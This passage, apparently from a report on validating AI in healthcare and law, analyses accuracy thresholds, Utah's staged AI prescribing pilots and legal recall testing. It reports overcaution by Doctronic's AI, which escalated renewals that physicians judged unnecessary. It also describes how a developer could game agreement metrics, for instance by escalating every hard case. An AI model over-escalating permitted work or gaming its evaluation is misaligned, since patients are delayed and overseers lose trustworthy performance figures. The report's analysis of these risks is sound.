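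| Blinded review of real visits | Whether the decisions on record improve | Whether patients recover any better |
| Randomised trial measuring patients' health | Whether patients benefit in that setting | Rare harms and small benefits, unless the trial is very large |

Studies lower in the table measure outcomes closer to what patients care about, but they need far more participants. The Kenyan trial could reliably detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. On the same assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events, such as hospital admissions or deaths, would take more than 100,000. GPT-4o, the model used in the Kenyan trial, was already dated when the results appeared, and the clinics would probably have replaced their model before a trial that large reported.

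For most uses, then, combining designs is the most practical approach. Blinded review of visits can show whether decisions are improving, and a trial can show whether patients are doing noticeably worse. A trial that also records the model's advice and what clinicians did with it can help explain a disappointing result. Without the data on red warnings, nobody could have told whether the Kenyan tool gave poor advice or clinicians disregarded good advice.

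None of these studies tested a model that treats patients by itself. Penda's clinicians could reject anything the tool suggested, and in the 2024 review they took no action on 48 of the 115 pieces of harmful advice. A system acting alone would lose that protection, although it would also carry out the good advice that clinicians ignored. The Kenyan results can't show which effect would be larger, so a developer who wants to remove the clinician needs separate evidence on the decisions the system would make unsupervised.

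## How accurate is accurate enough?

A validation needs an accuracy threshold before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that the system already meets. Developers and regulators can set a fixed accuracy level, require the system to match experts, calculate an acceptable error rate from the consequences of errors, or rule out certain errors regardless of average accuracy. High-stakes uses often need more than one of these criteria.

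### A fixed level

IDx-DR, an early AI system for eye screening, had to meet fixed levels of sensitivity and specificity. It checks photographs taken by ordinary clinic staff for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and no doctor reads the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. For the reference standard, expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre graded them by majority vote.

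The researchers planned the trial with input from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They set two numbers in advance for each measure.

| | Level to rule out | Target | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

IDx-DR passed because both confidence intervals lay entirely above the levels the trial had to rule out. The paper also reports that the results exceeded the targets. The estimates did, but the interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the trial does not establish that true sensitivity is above the 85% target. With 198 diseased participants, an observed sensitivity of about 81% would have been enough to rule out 75%. Anyone setting a threshold should therefore state whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval has to reach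 it.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, the first time it had allowed an AI system to make a diagnosis on its own. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that the product is now called LumineticsCore.

A fixed threshold is easy to check and applies equally to every developer, which helps explain why Utah's scheme for AI prescribing and the back-testing limits for banks' risk models both use one. But the number can be hard to justify. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute theirs to regulatory requirements and expected patient enrolment, not to an estimate of how much blindness each threshold would prevent.

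How hard an accuracy threshold is to meet also depends on the reference standard. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review, cites a Dutch study in which the IDx-DR system's sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% depending on how the researchers graded the disease. The system would have missed an 85% target under one grading standard and met it under another. An almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory set of images.

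### What US regulators ask for now

The levels for IDx-DR applied only to that product, and the FDA has not set a general accuracy level for AI devices. Manufacturers have to provide reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective for its intended use. Final FDA guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans for changing an AI device after authorisation. In broader guidance on AI software, the FDA asks developers to validate performance across representative populations and watch for problems after launch, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *AI as health care*. That guidance is still a draft, and the FDA has put finishing it on the lower-priority part of its agenda.

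In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), is explicitly not guidance and changes no policy. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington suggests that formal policy could be months or years away. The firm thinks the FDA does not intend to create a separate standard of evidence for generative AI.

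Under the approach in the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices, the evidence a developer needs would depend on how independently the system acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk, even though both systems only give information.

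Developers would set their pass marks in advance, but the paper does not propose any. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that it also gives no method for deriving pass marks when a system's outputs vary. She thinks this question should arguably come before the discussion of risk and testing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), wants developers to test systems on each intended task instead of for a general "competency". The Chamber is a business lobby with an interest in lighter regulation, but this point is sound because exam scores have been a poor guide to performance on real hospital notes.

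### Parity with experts

A parity threshold uses the experts' performance instead of a fixed number. No study can prove that two groups are exactly equal, so researchers choose a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest shortfall against experts at which they will still call the system no worse. They then calculate a confidence interval for the system's accuracy minus the experts'. With a margin of five percentage points, the system passes only if the whole interval is above −5.

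Suppose experts are right on 90% of cases and the system is truly as good. If the system and the experts judge separate sets of cases, the number needed in each set is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 565

The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a system that is really five points worse to 2.5%. The 0.84 gives an equally good system an 80% chance of passing (80% power). A margin of two points would require about 3,500 cases in each set, and a margin of ten points about 140. If the system and the experts judge the same cases, 565 in total are enough when their errors are unrelated, and fewer are needed when they tend to fail on the same cases.

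The result depends heavily on the margin. A five-point margin lets the error rate rise from 10% to 15%, which means 50% more mistakes. Poor labels also make it easier to pass. If 20% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a true gap of seven points between the system and the experts would be measured as about four, which is within the margin.

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a ChatGPT model with two intensive care specialists at predicting a complication of brain haemorrhage. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a patient who develops the complication received a higher risk estimate than one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5. The researchers chose a margin of 0.10 because the model would only assist clinicians and because an earlier study of stroke scans had used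 the same margin.

That margin is wide for such a difficult prediction. The better specialist scored 0.724 on the first day's data. A model that scored 0.624 would have been within the margin with only slightly more than half of that specialist's advantage over guessing.

The model scored 0.703 on the first day's data with its exact percentages, but 0.666 when the researchers converted them to the specialists' four bands, which left more patients tied. It then trailed one specialist by 0.058 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.109) and the other by 0.046 (from 0.105 behind to 0.010 ahead). Both intervals crossed the margin, so the model no longer passed in that phase. The first interval also excludes zero, which is evidence that the model was worse than that specialist. Asking the specialists for percentages would have been a better way to make the comparison fair, because it would not have discarded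 any information.

### Weighing the costs of error

A threshold can also come from what errors cost. Suppose a clinic pays $20 for a doctor to review each of a system's decisions, and a harmful error costs $10,000. Assuming that review catches every error, it pays for itself only if the expected cost of errors is more than $20 per case. The break-even error rate is:

$20 / $10,000 = 0.2%, or 1 in 500

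By the rule of three, about 1,500 cases with no harmful errors would support using the system without review. If one case has a harmful error, the clinic needs about 2,400 cases in total.

With this method, the threshold depends on the cost of an error. If an error cost $100, the clinic could tolerate an error rate of 20%. If it cost $1 million, the limit would be 1 in 50,000, and the clinic would need 150,000 cases without an error to support a claim that the system met it.

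The sum leaves out several things that could change the decision:

- Reviewers miss errors. If they catch only half, review is worth half as much and the break-even rate doubles to 0.4%. Taken literally, this means that poor reviewers justify a less accurate system, when the better response may be to improve the review.
- The clinic saves the $20, but the patient suffers most of the harm. A calculation that counts only the clinic's losses will set the threshold too low.
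- An average cost can hide disasters. If 99 out of 100 harmful errors cost $100 and the other costs $1 million, the average is still about $10,000. At the break-even rate, the million-dollar error occurs once in 50,000 cases, so a test of 1,500 will almost certainly miss it.
- Software can repeat a mistake across thousands of patients before anyone notices, whereas one doctor's misunderstanding affects only that doctor's patients.
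- Review takes time, and a patient may be harmed while waiting for it. This favours unreviewed use.

The consequences of errors also determine how cautious a system should be. In the haemorrhage study, the model rated 3% to 12% of the patients who developed the complication as low-risk, depending on the phase, compared with 12% to 23% for the specialists. The model missed fewer of these patients because it rated fewer patients as low-risk overall (22%, compared with about 40% for the specialists), not because it was better at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients. Using it would therefore also have sent more healthy patients for extra monitoring.

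Decision-curve analysis expresses that trade-off as a single number. If doctors would monitor anyone with at least a 20% risk, they accept four unnecessary rounds of monitoring for every patient who needs it. The analysis therefore adds one point for each complication caught and subtracts a quarter of a point for each false alarm. The model scored higher than monitoring everyone or no one when doctors were willing to act on low or moderate risks, but about the same as the specialists.

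### Ruling out certain errors

Some errors seem unacceptable however accurate a system is on average. Renewing 10,000 prescriptions correctly should not excuse giving a pregnant woman a drug that causes birth defects. Developers can fail any system that makes such an error during testing. They can also build in hard stops, which are conditions such as pregnancy or suicidality that must always send the case to a human.

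Banning certain errors outright prevents good performance on easy cases from making up for a dangerous mistake. But nobody can prove an error rate of zero, and under a rule of "no errors in testing", developers who test more thoroughly are more likely to fail. For example, a system that makes a banned error once in every 1,000 high-risk cases has a 5% chance of failing a test of 50 such cases and a 63% chance of failing a test of 1,000. The rule therefore also has to specify the number of cases.

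A ban on a type of error also has to be achievable. In the haemorrhage study, a ban on giving a low-risk rating to patients who later developed the complication would have disqualified the model and both specialists in every phase. Such a ban makes more sense for errors that a careful person can reliably avoid, such as ignoring an allergy in the notes. Hard stops have a similar limit, because the system must detect the condition before it can stop. A patient may not know that she is pregnant, and many people who are suicidal do not mention it.

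Bans can also make a system too cautious, since a system that sends everybody to hospital will never miss an emergency. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper treats unnecessary escalation as a failure too. The Chamber wants the risk assessment to count harm from too much caution as well as too little. A ban therefore needs to come with a limit on false alarms.

### Letting the system pass on uncertain cases

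A system does not have to answer every case. If it can rank cases by confidence and recognise the ones it is likely to get wrong, it can pass those to a person and be more accurate on the rest. Coverage is the share of cases it answers itself.

| Cases the model answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 70 | 93.0% |
| The most confident 900 | 90% | 34 | 96.2% |
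| The most confident 700 | 70% | 14 | 98.0% |

The developer could truthfully advertise any of the three accuracy figures. Unless the developer also reports coverage, a buyer cannot tell whether a system with 98% accuracy handles most of the work or answers only the easiest cases. The human baseline must come from the same cases the system answered, because experts will also do better on the easiest 700.

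Referring cases to people improves overall accuracy only if they do better on those cases than the model would have. In the example, the model was right on 244 (81%) of the 300 cases where it was least confident. If the doctors who review them are right on 80%, overall accuracy falls from 93.0% to 92.6%, even though the clinic has paid for 300 reviews.

The IDx-DR trial shows how much the handling of unanswered cases can affect measured accuracy. Of 852 participants with a reference grade, 33 got no result because their photographs were not good enough, and ten of those had the disease. Without any correction, IDx-DR caught 173 of the 198 diseased patients it assessed, or 87.4%. Counting the other ten as missed lowers sensitivity to 83.2%, below the 85% target. If clinics refer everyone without a result to an eye specialist, sensitivity rises to 88.0%, but specificity falls from 89.5% to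 86.3% because the referrals include 23 people without the disease. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* also found lower sensitivity and specificity at every level of disease when it included patients without a usable image.

A language model's own confidence may be a poor guide to its errors. In the haemorrhage study, the model's average confidence was about 74% when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. Its most confident predictions were more accurate than the others, but about a quarter were still wrong. Repeating the question would probably not have exposed many of these errors, because the model's answers barely changed between runs. Developers need to test whether the signal that triggers a referral predicts mistakes, using cases they did not use to choose it.

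### Averages and subgroups

A system can also meet an overall accuracy threshold while working badly for one group of people. Suppose it is right for 70% of patients in a group that makes up 5% of the total, and for 96% of all other patients. Its overall accuracy is 94.7%, so it would pass a threshold of 90%.

Developers can set a minimum accuracy for each important group, but checking it takes many more cases. A random sample of 1,000 people would include only about 50 from a group that makes up 5% of the population. If the system were right on 45 of them, the 95% interval would run from 79% to 96%, which is too wide to show that the system meets a 90% threshold for that group. Developers can oversample the group to get a narrower interval.

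Testing more groups makes a good system more likely to fail at least one by chance. A system with a 90% chance of passing in each of ten independent groups has only a 35% chance of passing in all ten. Evaluators should therefore choose the groups in advance, based on a plausible reason why the system might fail, and collect more data when a result is unclear. Subgroup performance is one of the ten areas of testing in the FDA's discussion paper. Innolitics reports that this area would cover dialect and literacy as well as demographics.

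Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant differences in IDx-DR's sensitivity by age, sex, race or ethnicity, but with only 198 diseased participants the trial could have missed a moderate difference. The comparison also covers only people with usable results. By the paper's counts, 34 of 265 Black participants (13%) had no analysable result, compared with 39 of the other 627 (6%). The paper reports no significant difference by race, but chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Some of these cases were missing reference grades, so the AI did not cause all of them. Still, a system can be equally accurate for two groups when it gives a result, yet serve one group worse because it gives that group results less often.

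Sometimes a validation sample leaves out the group most at risk. The haemorrhage study excluded 13 patients who died or were declared brain-dead before the fifth day, because it needed data from that day. The main analysis also left out 15 severely ill patients whose outcome the panel could not determine. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform on the sickest patients.

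### Which human should the system have to match?

The FDA's paper raises this question but doesn't answer it. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two possible benchmarks, a panel whose consensus reflects the standard of care or "a median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the agency is unsure whether to use generalists or specialists, and is also asking when to test a clinician and a device together instead of the device alone.

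One argument for requiring a system only to match the average practitioner is that most people see one. If the system is at least that good, refusing to use it until it matches the best doctor in the country protects nobody. But "average" can mean the median or the mean, and the two can differ widely. Suppose nine doctors make errors in 2% of cases and a tenth does so in 30%. The median doctor's error rate is 2%, but a patient assigned to one of the ten at random faces a 4.8% risk. Replacing all ten doctors with a system that has a 4% error rate would reduce the total number of errors, but it would double the risk for the nine in ten patients who would otherwise have seen one of the better doctors.

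Supporters of a higher standard can point out that a hospital can use the same system for every patient, which it cannot do with its best doctor. Every patient is then exposed to the system's mistakes. But the best doctor is hard to identify. If ten doctors whose true accuracy is 80% each answer 50 cases, the top scorer will get about 88% through luck. A panel's consensus is also usually more accurate than its individual members, so a system that has to match it must do better than the doctors it would replace.

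Comparing the system with the care people would otherwise get can justify a lower threshold than either. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. They also cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged on the same grading scale the trial used.

Suppose 1,000 people have the disease, 500 of them see a specialist, and the specialists catch 73%, or 365 people. A system in ordinary clinics with a sensitivity of only 60% would find 540 if it reached 900 people. The gain would come from people who had not been examined before. If the 500 who already saw a specialist switched to the system, it would find only 300 of them instead of 365. A low standard can also become permanent if a health service stops trying to provide specialists because the software is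 available.

The comparator should therefore depend on whom the system would replace. A system that replaces specialists should have to match them, but a lower standard is defensible where people would otherwise get no care, if the system still avoids the worst errors. Finding disease helps patients only if they then get treatment, and there is very little direct evidence that AI systems benefit patients. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports a study which found that only three of more than 1,300 cleared AI devices had been evaluated for their effect on patients' outcomes.

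## How do staged approvals work in practice?

Utah has applied several of these kinds of threshold in its AI prescribing pilots. Under staged approval, the state reduces human review step by step as a system meets its targets. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. Its first clinical agreement, signed in October 2025, was with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

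### Doctronic's three stages

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network, and the AI asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. The AI then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. The system covers about 190 drugs. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

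The signed contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three stages.

| Stage | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

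The agreement lists "physician concordance rate" as a benchmark for the first stage but gives no number for it. Doctronic therefore had to measure the rate but did not have to reach a particular level, and the state could decide what was good enough after seeing the result.

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, which its two founders co-wrote. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The plans must have matched in nearly all the visits where the diagnoses differed, so either the diagnoses were similar or the test for a matching plan was loose. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a state spokesperson said Doctronic's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. That figure appears to come from the same study, which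 did not test renewals. An urgent-care doctor decides how to treat a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on whether a drug the patient already takes is still safe and working.

The third stage is much weaker at catching rare mistakes than the first two. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and makes a dangerous mistake in two of them. A 5% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one, so physicians would take about ten months on average to find the first. A 10% sample would halve that time. Doctronic also uses a language model to check every conversation, which could find mistakes sooner, but only those the model can detect.

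### The first five months of data

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

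From these percentages we can reconstruct what happened in every 100 cases.

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI escalates | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

The AI and the physicians agreed in 65.5% + 19.3% = 84.8% of cases. A program that renewed everything would have matched the physicians in 74% of cases. Chance alone would produce agreement of (0.72 × 0.742) + (0.28 × 0.258) = 0.606, so Cohen's kappa is (0.848 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606) = 0.61.

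The calculation counts a request for more information as a decision not to renew, and "overly cautious" as a decision to renew. It also assumes that physicians judged both groups of cases on the same information. They may not have, because patients the AI turns down can have a free video consultation, which may give the physician information the AI lacked. True independent agreement is probably lower than 85%. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and seeing the AI's decisions first may have anchored them towards agreeing.

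The two kinds of disagreement also have different consequences. An overly cautious escalation delays the patient. But if the AI had been working alone, 9% of its renewals would have gone to a pharmacy without information that a physician wanted to see first. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce overcaution but could increase the 9%, and the agreement rates above predate any such change.

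Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases. If there were 250 cases, with the AI recommending renewal in 180, the 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure would run from about 86% to 94%.

### Where the 97% figure comes from

The state also reported that physicians found the AI's recommended renewals appropriate in 97% of cases. This figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case and usually judged the request unnecessary. These second reviews raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97%.

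Because the second physician reviewed only the disagreements, this review could only raise the score. A second physician would probably have objected to some of the 91% of renewals that the first approved. If the order of the physicians makes no difference, these missing objections should be about as common as the first physician's objections that the second overruled.

| First physician | Second physician | Share of recommended renewals |
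|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | 85% |
| Approves | Wants more information | 6% (estimated) |
| Wants more information | Approves | 6% |
| Wants more information | Wants more information | 3% |

On this estimate, the two physicians would both approve 85% of the renewals. The same data could therefore give an approval rate of 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether approval must come from both physicians, one chosen at random, or either.

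State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. In the table, two physicians agree on 85% + 3% = 88% of the recommended renewals, and each agrees with the AI on 91%, so the claim is plausible, at least for these cases. But the second physicians may have known that a colleague had already objected, and all the physicians judged the AI's recommendation without first reaching their own decision. A stronger test would give two physicians the same requests without the AI's recommendation and compare all three answers.

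Agreement also does little to show what the AI failed to find out, because reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. For example, the invented patient whose potassium had risen on lisinopril and spironolactone, both on Doctronic's list, might tell the AI that she had had her blood test without knowing that the result was abnormal. A reviewing physician might well approve the renewal, and this dangerous decision would count as agreement.

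About three months into the pilot, the office said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents to it. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate. This is reassuring about the service patients received, but a physician had approved every prescription, so it is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be without that approval.

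### Legion Health's numerical thresholds

Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, does set sample sizes and agreement thresholds. According to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians review the first 250 requests before they go to the pharmacy and must agree with the AI in more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after they go to the pharmacy and must agree in more than 99%. Monthly reviews of random samples follow.

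Legion's hard stops include suicidality, signs of mania, pregnancy and severe side effects. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* also lists worsening symptoms and a mismatch in the patient's identity or prescription. The AI cannot renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines.

More than 98% of 250 means at least 246 agreements, so the system can have no more than four disagreements. If its true agreement rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of passing is the sum of the probabilities of zero to four disagreements:

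P(pass) = Σ C(250, k) × (1 − p)ᵏ × p²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose which k requests produce a disagreement. The second test works the same way, with at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests.

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Less than 0.1% |
| 98% | 44% | Less than 1% |
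| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The first test is fairly good at stopping a system that agrees with physicians 95% of the time, which would pass about once in 200 attempts. It is much worse at separating 97% agreement from 98%. The second test is considerably stricter, but up to 1,000 renewals go to pharmacies without prior review before it produces a result. A system with 98% agreement would have a 44% chance of reaching that stage, where it would produce about 20 disagreements.

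Retries would weaken the first test further. If a company could try once more with another 250 requests after failing, a system with 98% agreement would have a 69% chance of passing on one of the two attempts. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says that a pilot cannot advance if it misses a benchmark, but it sets no limit on later attempts.

### Would a second physician pass?

A physician would need to agree with colleagues on about 98.1% of requests to have a 50% chance of passing Legion's first test. Doctronic's data suggest that two physicians agree on about 88% of recommended renewals, and at that rate the chance of passing is about one in a billion. Human prescribers could not meet MYCIN's 90% target either.

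The comparison is rough because Legion covers a narrower set of drugs and physicians may agree more about them. Even so, a 98% threshold would be very hard to reach unless physicians saw the AI's recommendation first.

A company could also raise its agreement rate without making better decisions. It could count a case as agreement if either of two physicians approves, which would have added six percentage points to Doctronic's figure. If physicians rarely object to escalations, it could also escalate every difficult case. The terms of approval should therefore state who judges each case, what they see beforehand and how escalations count.

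### Nolla Health and new prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah went further and allowed Nolla Health's AI to diagnose acne and issue a first prescription. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must exclude anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

Published accounts of the stages in Nolla's pilot conflict. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a physician who approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, retrospectively reviews decisions up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. According to the state's FAQ page, two independent physicians approve every prescription in the first stage, and the pilot can apply to advance only after "hundreds of cases" with at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops. Physicians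 then review decisions weekly, and later check at least 10% of cases each month. The page covers more than one pilot of this type, which may explain the difference. The signed agreement determines which rules Nolla has to follow.

A 95% threshold is ambiguous with two physicians. If each agrees with the AI in 95% of cases and their objections are unrelated, both agree with it in only about 90%. Nolla would then pass if the state averaged the physicians' individual rates, but fail if the state counted only cases where both agreed.

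Meeting the rule against missed hard stops is stronger evidence when more people with those conditions have used the service. If 5% of patients have a condition on the list, the first 100 patients will include about five of them. Even if the service catches all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients in the long run. If it misses none in the first 500 patients, that upper limit falls to about 11%. The state could get better evidence by adding simulated patients with each condition.

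Nolla's 95% is lower than Legion's 98%, even though starting a treatment usually requires more judgement than continuing one. The lower number is defensible because an unsuitable skin cream seldom does as much harm as an unsuitable psychiatric drug. According to the FAQ page, the stages can also be reversed. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription.

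### Objections from doctors, and the state's replies

In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for Doctronic's pilot to stop immediately. It objected that the state had not consulted it before the launch. It also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and interactions and consider whether the dose is still right. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

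The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal in the first stage, and the pilot continued. This reply answered the worry about immediate danger but not the Board's main objection, which applies most strongly to the later stages, when a drug can reach the patient before a physician reviews the case. As a partial safeguard, the agreement limits how many times a patient can renew a drug before seeing a clinician. The office has since formed a working group with the Board to examine pilots and new proposals.

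Whether the AI should have to see a patient's medical records is a harder question. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the information available to Doctronic's AI with what clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. The comparison is fair for the AI's interview, which may be more thorough than a busy clinic's, but less fair for laboratory results, which a patient's regular doctor can usually look up. The state's slides for the Board list better access to records among the improvements to the pilot.

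Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford University, raised different concerns in a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. TechTarget reports that she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a mistake injures a patient. The state replies that patients keep all their legal remedies, that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription, and that companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

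The contract supports part of that reply, because it preserves the right to sue. But it also commits the state's licensing division not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, provided the physician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the FAQ page's assurance that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

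Mello also warned of scope creep, in which a company significantly changes an approved system with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Doctronic's founders hope to add injectable drugs, including treatments for diabetes. Under the contract, the office's director can amend the proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division, so an expansion would not automatically require new evidence. But the known changes so far have mostly made the pilot stricter. The office has removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

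### From 250 cases to 250 per group

The most important change is that each group of drugs now advances past the first stage separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. Under the original plan, the whole pilot could advance after 250 cases. The office still has to approve each move.

With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 cases would have averaged little more than one per drug. If anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, made up 4% of requests, the original first stage would have included about ten of them. Ten renewals without a dangerous mistake are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, whereas 250 anticoagulant renewals without one would lower that limit to 1.2%. The old rule would have let Doctronic renew anticoagulants independently based largely on its record with other drugs, such as allergy tablets, even though a mistake with an anticoagulant can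 cause a stroke or a serious bleed.

The new rule takes much longer to satisfy. Doctronic's list has at least nine classes of drug, and if the groups follow those classes, the first stage needs at least 2,250 prescriptions. Groups of commonly prescribed drugs will finish well before groups of rarely prescribed ones. Grouping can also hide differences between drugs. For example, the heart and blood pressure class includes some that need regular blood tests and others that need very little monitoring.

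According to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in its first stage seven months after it began. Doctronic's initial 12-month term ended in October 2026. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the FAQ page mentions up to two. In late October, that page still described any continuation as the office's decision and recorded no outcome.

The office had also started an independent evaluation, because Doctronic's own physicians supplied the early data. The FAQ page gives no results from it. The American College of Physicians has urged the Board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. An evaluation could supply some of that evidence if outside physicians with access to the patients' full records judged a random sample of requests before seeing the AI's decisions.

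## How is AI reasoning validated in law?

Lawyers were checking software against expert judgement decades before Utah's pilots, though on a narrower task. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents it holds, which can mean finding a few thousand among a million. Software does much of the searching, and lawyers sample the results to estimate what it missed. Tests of legal reasoning are newer and less settled, partly because lawyers often disagree about the right answer.

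### Finding out what a search missed

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. Precision is the share of the retrieved documents that are relevant. Lawyers can judge precision by reading the retrieved documents, but they cannot judge recall that way because they don't see the relevant documents the search missed.

In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) found that lawyers can badly misjudge recall. They tested IBM's search software on almost 40,000 documents collected for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals ran keyword searches for each one. The lawyers could ask for as many revisions as they liked, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found what was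 needed, which they had defined as at least 75% of the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron then drew random samples from the documents that the searches had not retrieved, concentrating on parts of the database likely to contain relevant ones. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their own search results. Across the 40 requests used for measurement, precision averaged 79% and recall only 20%. Only one search reached 75% recall. True recall may have been even lower, because the unsampled parts of the database could have contained more relevant documents.

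The searches looked successful because the lawyers had seen only the retrieved documents, and about four-fifths of those were relevant. But a keyword search works only if the searcher can predict the words that other people used, so a search for "accident" will miss a memo that mentions only "what happened on Tuesday".

### The elusion test

An elusion test estimates recall by sampling the documents that a search or review has set aside. Suppose a review finds 16,000 relevant documents and sets aside 800,000 others. Lawyers read a random 2,400 of those and find 12 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 12 / 2,400 = 0.5%, so the review missed about 0.5% × 800,000 = 4,000 relevant documents.

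Recall = 16,000 / (16,000 + 4,000) = 80%

Because twelve is a small number, the 95% confidence interval for the number of missed documents is wide, from about 2,100 to 7,000. Recall could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 89%.

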